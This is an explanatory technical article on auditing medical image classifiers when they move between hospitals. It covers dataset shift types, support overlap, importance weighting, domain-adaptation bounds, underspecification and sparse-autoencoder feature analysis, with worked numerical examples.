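# Auditing coverage of vision classifiers under clinical dataset shift

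## What changes when an image classifier moves to another hospital?

A medical image classifier is a computer program that assigns a diagnosis to an image of a patient, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the skin. Developers fit the program to images already labeled with a diagnosis, then test it on images held back from the same collection. The hospital that later adopts it has different patients and different machines. Researchers call the developers' setting the source and the adopting hospital's setting the target. Any difference between the two in the images or their labels is a dataset shift.

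In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a classifier can lose in such a move. Their classifier sorted skin lesions into melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer), naevi (ordinary moles) and benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths). Most of the 11,259 source images were dermoscopic, taken through a lit magnifying lens. The team then tested the classifier, without any adjustment, on 1,376 smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection. Balanced accuracy fell by 14.62 percentage points, from about 76.5% to 61.9%. AUROC fell by only 0.046, from 0.926 to 0.880.

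The mix of diagnoses changed along with the camera. Naevi fell from 69.8% of the source images to 17.7% of the target images, while basal cell carcinoma rose from 5.3% to 61.4%.

### What the measures measure

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the classifier does not flag. Balanced accuracy averages the sensitivities for all the diagnoses, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. All three depend on a decision rule, usually a threshold on the classifier's score. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

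A classifier can keep its AUROC and still make much worse decisions. For melanoma, Shakir and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.862 at the source and 0.863 at the target, yet sensitivity dropped from about 67% to 41%. At the target, the classifier still ranked melanomas above other lesions about as well as before, but it misclassified 43% of melanomas as naevi.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found the same problem with Google's mammography system. They ran it silently at two British screening services in 2023, using a threshold set on older images. The AUROC was 0.98, as in their retrospective study. But the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, so the team had to reset the threshold.

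If a classifier is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted. In the skin-lesion study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6.14% on source images to 21.11% on the smartphone photographs. A correction fitted to source images reduced the gap on the photographs to 11.63%, still well above the uncorrected gap on source images.

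### From pixels to a probability

To a classifier, an image is a grid of numbers. The first layer of the network computes many weighted sums over small patches of that grid and passes each through a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger combinations. The last layer produces one score per diagnosis, and a formula known as softmax converts the scores s into probabilities:

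p(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four diagnoses, for example, become probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

Training adjusts the weights until the correct diagnoses receive high probabilities, but it does not check whether the patterns that raise those probabilities are related to disease. It therefore keeps shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the source data without being evidence of the disease.

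Training from random weights takes many labelled images, which hospitals seldom have, so many developers start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) describes this as the common default in dental imaging, on the grounds that early layers capture generic edges and textures. *A scoping review of transfer learning research on medical image analysis* (2020) describes two ways to do it. Developers can freeze the pretrained layers and train only a new final classifier on their output, or they can fine-tune all the weights on medical images.

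Researchers disagree about how much pretraining on photographs helps. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found little benefit on two large medical tasks, where small, simple networks did about as well as larger ones. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) replied that pretraining helps in most cases, and that an important reason is the reuse of features learned from the photographs.

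More recent comparisons mostly favour pretraining. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, fine-tuned networks on American chest X-rays. Starting from ImageNet weights raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80 for a conventional network and from 0.65 to 0.78 for a small transformer, a newer design that depends more on its starting weights. On X-rays from Hanoi, which neither network had seen in training, the transformer gained even more, rising from 0.59 to 0.81. For retinal images, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, found that pretraining improved accuracy by 5 to 18 points over random weights. Pretraining on retinal images instead of photographs was worthwhile only for grading diabetic retinopathy. So a clinical classifier often begins with features learned from everyday photographs, and fine-tuning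 changes them by an amount that nobody specifies in advance.

### Five kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sorted dataset shifts by what changes. They write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's real anatomy, which the image records imperfectly. P(Y) is the frequency of each label, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images from patients with a given label.

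**Population shift** changes P(Z), the mix of patients being imaged. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight networks on chest X-rays of adults and tested them on children. AUROC fell from about 92% to about 78%, and every network lost more than ten points. The comparison does not isolate age, because three radiologists labelled each adult training image and only one labelled each child's.

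**Acquisition shift** changes P(X|Z), so the same anatomy yields a different image. Even a software update can cause it. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected settings from 498 British mammography systems for *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* and found two to seven software versions in use for each model of machine. They cite a case in which an AI reader began recalling about four times as many cases after an upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, though the change was hardly visible to the human eye.

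**Annotation shift** changes P(Y|X), so the same image would receive a different label. In the skin-lesion study, for example, one of the source collections uses a broad category of benign keratosis, whereas the smartphone collection labels only a narrower type, and the researchers had to treat the two as one diagnosis.

**Manifestation shift** is a change in P(Z|Y), how a disease appears in the body. Tuberculosis often leaves cavities in the lungs, but less often in patients with advanced HIV. According to the review *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, two commercial X-ray readers lost about 13 percentage points of sensitivity in people with HIV, while a third showed no statistically significant loss.

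**Prevalence shift** changes P(Y), how common the disease is, while P(X|Y), how sick and healthy patients each look in the images, stays fixed. It often arises from how developers collect data. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that research collections tend to contain far more cases of a rare disease than a clinic would see. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) treats this mismatch as a central difficulty in detecting early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus.

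Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) preserved, but some papers state this condition wrongly. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) preserved, which cannot be right in general. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) is proportional to P(X|Y) × P(Y), so if the disease becomes rarer and its appearance stays the same, a given image is weaker evidence for the diagnosis.

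Suppose a shadow is nine times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, 90% of those with the shadow have the disease; if one in a hundred is sick, about 8% do. The probability of disease given the image, P(Y|X), therefore changes with prevalence even when the distribution of images within each disease group, P(X|Y), stays fixed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) correctly gives fixed P(X|Y) as the condition for this kind of shift. Fixed P(Y|X) is the condition for covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the probability of disease given each image does not. Confusing the two conditions does not seem to have affected the method of Roschewitz and colleagues, which resamples source images separately for each label and so relies on P(X|Y) staying fixed.

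The correct definition lets us work out which measures should change. If patients with each diagnosis look the same as before, the sensitivity for each diagnosis stays the same, as do specificity and AUROC when there are only two diagnoses, but the proportion of positive results that are correct changes with how common the disease is. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) illustrates this with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both settings. If half the patients are ill, 89% of its positive results are correct; if one in twenty is ill, 30% are. Across 30 medical tasks, the same paper links prevalence shift to poor calibration, poorly chosen decision rules and test scores that no longer describe performance.

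Balanced accuracy is an average of sensitivities, so a change in the mix of diagnoses could not by itself have lowered the skin-lesion result by 14.62 points. Something within the diagnoses must also have changed. Shakir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by drawing 52 images of each diagnosis from both settings, 10,000 times. They compared macro-F1, which also counts how often positive predictions are correct and therefore depends on prevalence. The gap shrank from 19.35 points to 14.81 but did not close. The smartphones' share of the remaining gap is unknown because the patients, the clinics and one of the label definitions also differed.

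### Several shifts at once

Real transfers are usually mixed in this way. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, took a mammogram classifier developed at Duke University and tested it on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a software vendor. The classifier first judges the margin of a mass, for instance whether it is smooth or spiky ("spiculated"), and from that estimates whether the mass is malignant. Moffett and colleagues went through the taxonomy of Castro and colleagues and found reason to suspect all five shifts. Four of them are visible in the records of the test images:

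| Shift | Duke (source) | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population: patients aged 50 or under | 17% | 30% | 10% |
| Prevalence: malignant cases | 36 of 78 | 27 of 103 | 447 of 449 |
| Acquisition: machines | mostly GE, some Hologic | all Hologic | GE, Hologic and Siemens |
| Annotation: margin labels | one specialist | several radiologists, during routine screening | several radiologists, noting only spiculated or not |

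The researchers inferred manifestation shift from the results, reasoning that a training set of 516 lesions probably lacked some of the forms that masses take elsewhere.

The AUROC for classifying mass margins fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory. It fell about as far for two comparison networks trained on the same images. For malignancy, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.74, with overlapping confidence intervals. Part of the drop for margins may reflect disagreement among radiologists, who label margins by judgement, whereas biopsies had established which masses were malignant. It is unclear how much of the drop this explains, because nobody relabelled the Emory images by Duke's standard.

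### Two kinds of audit evidence

Besides test scores, an auditor can bring evidence from feature analysis done at the source. A feature is a pattern the network responds to, represented as a direction in its activations. An analyst looks for such directions, inspects the images that activate each one most strongly, and may suppress a direction to see whether the diagnosis changes. Some analysts use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns many features at once. They hope to catch shortcuts before they do harm. In a hypothetical example from Castro and colleagues, a prostate-cancer model trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men might learn to use image quality as a sign of risk.

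The breast-mass study used a simpler form of this evidence, a map of the image regions that support the classifier's prediction. The box marking the lesion contained 94% of the strong activation at Duke, 100% at Emory and 92% at iCAD. Looser boxes at Emory may have raised its figure. Even so, the classifier seems to have kept relying on the lesion region while misjudging the lesion's margin far more often, so the maps gave no warning of the errors.

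The other kind is the out-of-distribution (OOD) map. An OOD score is meant to measure how unlike the training data an image is, and a cut-off on that score divides the network's feature space into familiar and unfamiliar regions. An auditor could then rely on results from the source data for familiar images and send the rest to a doctor. The danger is a silent failure, a wrong prediction that the score does not flag.

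Shakir and colleagues tested whether three scores computed from their classifier's outputs could separate source images from 362 clinical images of skin conditions outside its four diagnoses. The AUROCs were 0.502, 0.515 and 0.599, which is close to guessing. These results are for unknown diseases and don't show how well the scores would have separated the smartphone photographs from source images. The team also tested whether low confidence identified wrong answers, and it did so less well on the smartphone photographs (AUROC 0.695) than on source images (0.818).

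### Two meanings of coverage

Audit coverage is the share of cases at the new hospital for which the audit's evidence supports a conclusion about the classifier's behaviour. If an auditor has grounds to trust the original hospital's results for adults but not for children, and a fifth of the new hospital's patients are children, audit coverage is at most 80%.

Some classifiers return a short list of candidate diagnoses instead of a single one, and their prediction-set coverage is how often that list contains the true diagnosis. Shakir and colleagues set their lists to reach 90% coverage on source data. They measured 90.39% there and 84.24% on the smartphone photographs, even though the average list grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses. A list that always named all four diagnoses would have 100% coverage, but it would give a doctor no information and add nothing to audit coverage.

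The same study also uses "retained coverage" to mean the share of cases in which a confidence rule accepts the classifier's answer. That share fell from 32.37% to 11.50%. It doesn't measure whether an auditor has evidence that the rule still works on the new patients.

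## What must hold for old test evidence to cover new patients?

An auditor who applies a classifier's old test results to a new hospital's patients needs five premises. In these premises, a kind of image is a group of images that are alike in whatever affects the classifier's accuracy, such as the device, the stage of the disease or the patient's age. A representation is the description of an image that the auditor uses, which may be as coarse as the device's name or as detailed as the network's activations.

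| | Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every kind of target image occurs in the source data. | Trials of OOD scores on medical images; tests for a shift across a batch of images |
| 2 | The same image warrants the same label in both settings. | Attempts to estimate target accuracy without labels; local labels themselves |
| 3 | The audit's representation keeps the differences that matter. | Comparisons of features from photographs with features from clinical images; searches for shortcuts by feature analysis |
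| 4 | The developers tested each relevant subgroup often enough. | Calculations of how many labelled cases an estimate needs |
| 5 | A warning score flags unfamiliar images whenever the classifier would err on them. | Experiments that look for harmful changes the scores miss |

If the first four premises hold, the auditor can expect the classifier to be as accurate on each kind of image at the target as it was at the source. Premise 5 is a fallback for kinds of image that the source data lack. This gap does little harm if the OOD score flags every such image that the classifier would get wrong, so that a doctor reads it instead. That requirement is demanding because an OOD score only rates how unfamiliar an image is, and classifiers get some unfamiliar images right.

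Annotation shift breaks premise 2, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy short of recalibrating the labels or relabelling some images. Prevalence shift can also break premise 2 when the image leaves the diagnosis in doubt, as the shadow did in the earlier example. An auditor who knows how common the disease is at the new hospital can correct for prevalence shift by weighting source cases by diagnosis. The method below weights them by image instead, and works only if premise 2 holds.

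### Support overlap and importance weighting

The support of a distribution is the set of images that can occur under it. The source data have support overlap with the target if every image that can occur at the new hospital could also have occurred at the old one. The reverse need not hold, because source images that could not occur at the new hospital do no harm.

With overlap, an auditor can correct for a different mix of images by importance weighting. Each source test case x gets a weight equal to its probability at the target divided by its probability at the source:

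w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

The weighted share of correct answers then estimates accuracy at the target. For this to work, p_s(x) must stay above some fixed positive number for every image that can occur at the target (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*). Dockès and colleagues give a simple case where this condition fails. If a heart-failure dataset contains only men, no weights can make it resemble the general population.

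Suppose that 95% of a classifier's test images came from device A, on which it is right 95% of the time, and 5% from device B, on which it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 93.75%. At the new hospital, 20% of images come from device A and 80% from device B. To match the test set to this mix, each case from A gets a weight of 0.20/0.95, about 0.21, and each case from B gets a weight of 0.80/0.05, or 16. Expected accuracy falls to 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70, or 75%, although the classifier's accuracy on each device has not changed.

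The 75% is also a much rougher figure than the 93.75%. If the source test set had 1,000 cases, only 50 came from device B, and each of them now counts 16 times. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which here gives 1,000² / 12,842, or about 78. The weighted estimate is about as precise as a plain average over 78 cases. Its margin of error at 95% confidence is about ten percentage points either way, against 1.5 points for the source accuracy. A test set of 1,000 can therefore satisfy premise 4 for the old hospital and fail it for the new one.

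Now suppose that the new hospital takes 20% of its images on device A, 50% on device B and 30% on device C. The developers never tested device C. Devices A and B contribute 0.19 + 0.35 = 0.54 to the accuracy, and device C could contribute anything from 0 to 0.30. The source data therefore show only that accuracy is between 54% and 84%, and a larger source test set would not narrow that range. Audit coverage is at most 70%, the share of images taken on devices A and B.

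A warning score could help. If it flags every image from device C, the classifier handles the other 70% of cases with an expected accuracy of 0.54/0.70, or 77%. If it flags only half of the device C images, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images is between 64% and 81%.

Johansson and colleagues prove a general bound that also counts every uncovered case as an error. In the example, the weighted error on devices A and B is 0.16 and the uncovered share is 0.30, so the error is at most 0.46. Their formula also has a cut-off for how common a kind of image must be at the source before the auditor relies on test results for it. With a cut-off above 5%, device B would count as poorly covered too, and the guaranteed accuracy would drop from 54% to 22.5%. A lower cut-off gives a better guarantee but bases it on noisier estimates.

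The example also assumes that device B's images at the new hospital resemble its images at the old one. Suppose the 70% accuracy on device B's images was an average of 90% on early referrals and 50% on late ones, in equal numbers, and the new hospital uses device B only for late referrals. Accuracy in the two-device case would then be 59% instead of 75%. The device name is too coarse a representation to distinguish early from late referrals, so premise 3 fails.

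Developers can use the same weights in training, with mixed results. Dockès and colleagues predicted which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers, using training and test groups of different ages. Weighting helped a simple linear model and hurt a more flexible one. They explain that a flexible model can already learn the right pattern for both young and old, so weighting only adds noise.

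### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not require overlap. Take a class H of classifiers, for instance all those that one network design can produce. For every classifier h in H, the target error ε_T(h) satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the source error. The divergence d(S, T) comes from comparing pairs of classifiers in H: for each pair, one takes the difference between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves:

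λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On target images, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on source images. On source images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

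An auditor can measure the source error from the old labels and estimate the divergence using only unlabelled images from both hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergences of this type by training a second classifier to tell the two settings apart, with better performance indicating a larger divergence. But the joint error λ includes a target error, which an auditor cannot compute without target labels. An auditor with enough target labels to estimate λ could instead measure the classifier's own target error directly, without using the bound.

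λ is plausibly small for many imaging tasks, since a good radiologist can often read images from both hospitals. Even then, the bound is too loose to be useful for a deep network. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of its flexibility. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, and 10,000 unlabelled images from each hospital, this term alone is about 0.57 at 95% confidence. Deep networks are far more flexible, so their bound on the error rate would exceed 100%.

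### What unlabelled images cannot settle

A better algorithm would not remove the need for an assumption like a small λ. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered every algorithm that learns from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They proved that even if premise 2 holds exactly, so that P(Y|X) is the same in both settings, adding only a small divergence or only a small λ does not guarantee success. In either case, however many images the algorithm receives, some labelling of the target images gives it an error of at least one half, with probability at least one half. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, with or without premise 2.

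One of their constructions places images at evenly spaced points along a line, with healthy source images at the odd-numbered points and diseased target images at the even-numbered points. No image occurs in both settings, so no image has two different labels, and premise 2 holds. The classifiers in this example split the line at a threshold, so they can barely separate the two sets of images. Yet the classifier that performs best on the source is wrong about nearly every target image. Formal overlap does not help, because the source could include each even-numbered point with some tiny probability and a sample of ordinary size would still miss them.

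If the target images had all been healthy, the algorithm would have received exactly the same data. So would an auditor checking a finished classifier. For any fixed classifier, the error rates under the two possible labellings add up to 100%, and the auditor cannot tell from the source labels or the unlabelled target images which labelling is true.

Importance weighting has the same weakness, as Ben-David and colleagues show. Suppose source images are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and are positive except between 0.7 and 0.9, while all target images lie between 0.9 and 1. Each available classifier labels images below a threshold positive and the rest negative. The best threshold for the unweighted source data is 0.7, which misclassifies only the images above 0.9. Weighting moves the threshold to 1, because only the source images above 0.9 resemble the target images. This cuts the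 target error from 100% to zero if the target images are positive, like the source images in that range, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are negative, which would violate premise 2.

These are worst cases. In practice, similar images usually have similar diagnoses, and theorists have proved some guarantees that assume both overlap and this kind of smoothness. Ben-David and Urner (*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, 2012) also describe settings in which unlabelled target images provably help. But they found that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of images needed can grow without limit as the set of possible images grows.

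An audit faces a further difficulty, because these guarantees assume that the diagnosis varies smoothly, whereas the auditor needs the classifier's errors to vary smoothly. The mammography software upgrade barely changed how the images looked and presumably did not change any woman's correct diagnosis, but it greatly changed the AI reader's decisions.

### Overlap in many dimensions

The more an auditor records about each image, the harder overlap is to satisfy. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed this for studies that compare treated with untreated people, in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Researchers prefer to adjust for many characteristics in such studies, because a longer list is less likely to omit something that affects both treatment and outcome. But a longer list also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, until some types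 of people appear in only one group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same trade-off.

The argument carries over if the two hospitals replace the two groups. Describing each image in more detail makes premise 2 more believable, since two images that match in every detail probably warrant the same label. It also makes premise 1 less believable, because fewer target images have a match at the source.

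Many small differences can together make two hospitals' images easy to tell apart. Suppose the images differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed measurements. With one measurement, the best possible classifier identifies the right hospital 52% of the time. With 100, it is right 69% of the time, and with 2,500, more than 99%.

D'Amour and colleagues study strict overlap, which for two hospitals requires that any image, whatever it looks like, has at least a fixed probability η of having come from each hospital. They prove that this limits how far the two hospitals' images can differ on average. With η at 10%, equal numbers of images from each hospital, and p independent measurements scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in means can be at most about 2.67/√p. That is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 measurements and 0.027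 for 10,000. The limit is looser when measurements are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, so using the number of pixels as p makes strict overlap look more restrictive than it is.

An auditor could respond by making claims only about images in the region of overlap, but that region can contain very few images. If some classifier can tell the two hospitals' images apart 99% of the time, then by another of their results, at most 10% of the pooled images have at least a one-in-ten chance of having come from each hospital. An audit needs only the weaker condition that target images have at least a one-in-ten chance of having come from the source hospital. With equal numbers of images from each hospital, the same reasoning shows that at most 18% of target images meet this condition.

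### Overlap in a learned representation

Images may not need to match pixel by pixel, because many differences between hospitals, such as a label in the corner of the film, have nothing to do with the diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues point out that researchers can often work with a summary of each person's characteristics, as long as it keeps everything that bears on the outcome. Overlap is then needed only in the summary, which is often easier to satisfy. For images, the network's activations are an obvious candidate for the summary.

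Some evidence for this comes from a standard test in which networks are trained on plain handwritten digits and then tested on digits printed over colour photographs. The two sets have no images in common, so they do not overlap at all in pixel space. Johansson and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, networks trained only on the plain digits still reached over 55% accuracy on the new ones. Accuracy rose to over 80% for networks that also had unlabelled examples of the new digits, and to over 95% for those with labelled examples. The networks had therefore learned something that applied to both types of digit, though labels still made a considerable difference.

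The reply works only if, among images with the same activations, each diagnosis is as common at the target as at the source. This is a precise form of premise 3. It holds if the activations keep all the information about the diagnosis that the image contains, or if whatever they lose matters equally in both settings. To extend their bound to learned representations, Johansson and colleagues have to add a term for the lost information, and they label that term unobservable.

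They show why with an example in which two numbers describe each image. We can call them lesion darkness and background brightness. The disease is present exactly when the lesion is dark. At the source, dark lesions always appear on dim backgrounds and pale lesions on bright ones. At the target, the pairing is reversed. A representation that keeps only the background has the same distribution at both hospitals, so it overlaps perfectly. It predicts every source label correctly and every target label incorrectly. A representation that keeps only the lesion also overlaps perfectly, but it predicts every label correctly at both hospitals. Without target labels or some knowledge of the disease, nobody can tell which representation will work at the target.

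Clinical classifiers are vulnerable to this problem because training does not remove shortcuts. Some developers also train networks to produce similar activations for data from two hospitals. Johansson and colleagues tested this kind of training on digits by removing some of the ten digits from the target data and leaving the source data complete. The networks did steadily worse as more digits were removed, even though the source still covered everything in the target. An auditor therefore learns little about accuracy from seeing that activations from two hospitals match.

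### Equal at the source, different at the target

In the lesion example, the source data do not determine which rule a network will learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do about equally well on held-out source data. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random initial weights.

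They distinguish underspecification from cases where the source data favour a bad rule. Surgeons sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and the ink may reflect things they know that the image does not otherwise show. A classifier that ignores the ink would then score worse at the source, so every well-trained classifier will tend to use it. With underspecification, a good classifier would score as well as a bad one, so developers cannot tell from source tests which they have.

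In their first image experiment, which used photographs, they trained a common network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. On average, two runs disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied positions and settings.

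The medical experiments followed the same plan on a smaller scale. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, the team fine-tuned ten copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet, varying only the random seed for fine-tuning. They tested the copies on 3,712 images from the usual test set and 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data. AUROC varied more between copies on the new camera type than on the usual test set (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. An auditor with only source data would have had no reason to prefer either copy.

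The evidence from skin images is weaker. The team again trained ten copies, this time of a classifier for skin conditions, and compared their accuracy within groups of patients on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest skin, to type VI, the darkest. They asked whether the copies differed more within each group than they would within random groups of the same size:

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
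|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory. One p-value of 0.03 among four comparisons is not very surprising, and the usual correction for multiple tests would raise it to 0.12. For type V, 109 images were too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

These experiments date from 2020 and used a convolutional network that was already a few years old, so current designs may vary by a different amount. More recent studies suggest that much of the loss at a new site is common to all networks. In the earlier examples of breast-mass margins and children's chest X-rays, the AUROC of every network fell substantially. Changes in the patients, machines or labels are probably the main cause, because random differences between training runs would not produce such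 uniform losses. Networks with similar average scores can still disagree about which patients are ill.

For an auditor, this means that test results and feature analyses apply only to the trained weights they came from. Even if the developers retrain the network on the same data and get the same score on the same source test, the new version may behave differently on images from a camera that neither version has seen.

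## Do features found on natural images describe clinical images?

A feature analysis depends on the images used in it as well as on the classifier's weights. If those images were everyday photographs, or scans from one hospital, the analysis may miss patterns that the classifier responds to in other images. If it does, Premise 3 fails, because the auditor's description of an image leaves out differences that matter.

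### How an analyst builds a feature dictionary

The analyst first runs many images through the network and records the activations at one layer. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues used 41,906 images of single blood cells. Their network, which was trained on blood cell images, divides each image into patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch.

The next step is to learn a dictionary of directions from these activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

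z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of dictionary entries plus a constant. Training looks for weights that make the following loss small, on average over all activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero, so a few entries account for each activation. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths.

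The *CytoSAE* dictionary has 49,152 entries, 64 for every number in the activation. About 57% of them were dead, meaning they never became active.

Finally, the analyst names each feature after viewing the images that activate it most strongly. For *CytoSAE*, a specialist with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 of the strongly activating features. One responded to eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) with large granules. Auditors can search such features for shortcuts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also describes an out-of-distribution score built on them.

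Naming features is the least reliable step. In a vision transformer, each patch's activation depends on the whole image, so the patch where a feature is strongest may not contain what triggers it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth but activated only when eyes and a nose were also present. Some features also have no obvious name. In *Glyph* (2026), an analysis of a CT network, radiology reports could explain only 52.5% of the image features linked to future disease. Radiologists could interpret many of the others by looking at the images.

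Older methods work without a dictionary. Feature visualisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described in 2017, generates an artificial image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. An activation atlas averages groups of activations from a large set of photographs and arranges synthetic images of these averages on a map. Like a dictionary, an atlas covers only the kinds of images used to build it.

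### The faithfulness gap

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains one way a dictionary can stop describing a network whose weights have not changed. Activations tend to concentrate along a few directions, and a dictionary learned from them favours those directions. But new inputs may produce activations that concentrate along other directions.

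To measure this, they compute the matrix M = E[h hᵀ], the average over activations h. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions with the most energy, or average squared activation. The top r of them span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. Let Π_ID and Π_OOD project onto the active subspaces for the original and the new inputs, and let Π_dec project onto the r leading directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

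Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A case with two dimensions and r = 1 shows what this means. Suppose all source activations lie along a horizontal line, and the dictionary has learned that direction. At the new hospital, the activations lie along a line rotated by 30°. The two projection matrices are

Π_dec = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Π_OOD = [0.75, 0.43; 0.43, 0.25]

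The squared differences between their entries add up to 0.5, so Δ is about 0.71. A new activation of length 1 has a horizontal part of cos 30°, or 0.87, so the dictionary captures 0.87², or 75%, of the activation's energy and loses 25%.

Lim and colleagues prove two propositions about the gap. The first applies to a dictionary that matches the source subspace exactly:

Δ ≤ (2/γ_ID) ‖M_OOD − M_ID‖_F

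Here γ_ID is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_ID. If it is small, a slight shift can swap the r-th direction with the next one. In the example, with activations of length 1, γ_ID is 1 and the matrices differ by 0.71, so the bound is 1.41, twice the actual gap.

The second proposition converts the gap into lost energy. Write L(Π) for the average energy that new activations lose when projected by Π. Then

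(γ_OOD/2) Δ² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_OOD) ≤ ((λ_1 − λ_d)/2) Δ²

where γ_OOD is the corresponding difference for M_OOD, and λ_1 and λ_d are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. The proposition holds because Δ²/2 measures how much of the dictionary's subspace lies outside the active one. Each unit of this misplacement costs at least γ_OOD and at most λ_1 − λ_d. In the example both limits equal 0.25, which matches the 25% loss.

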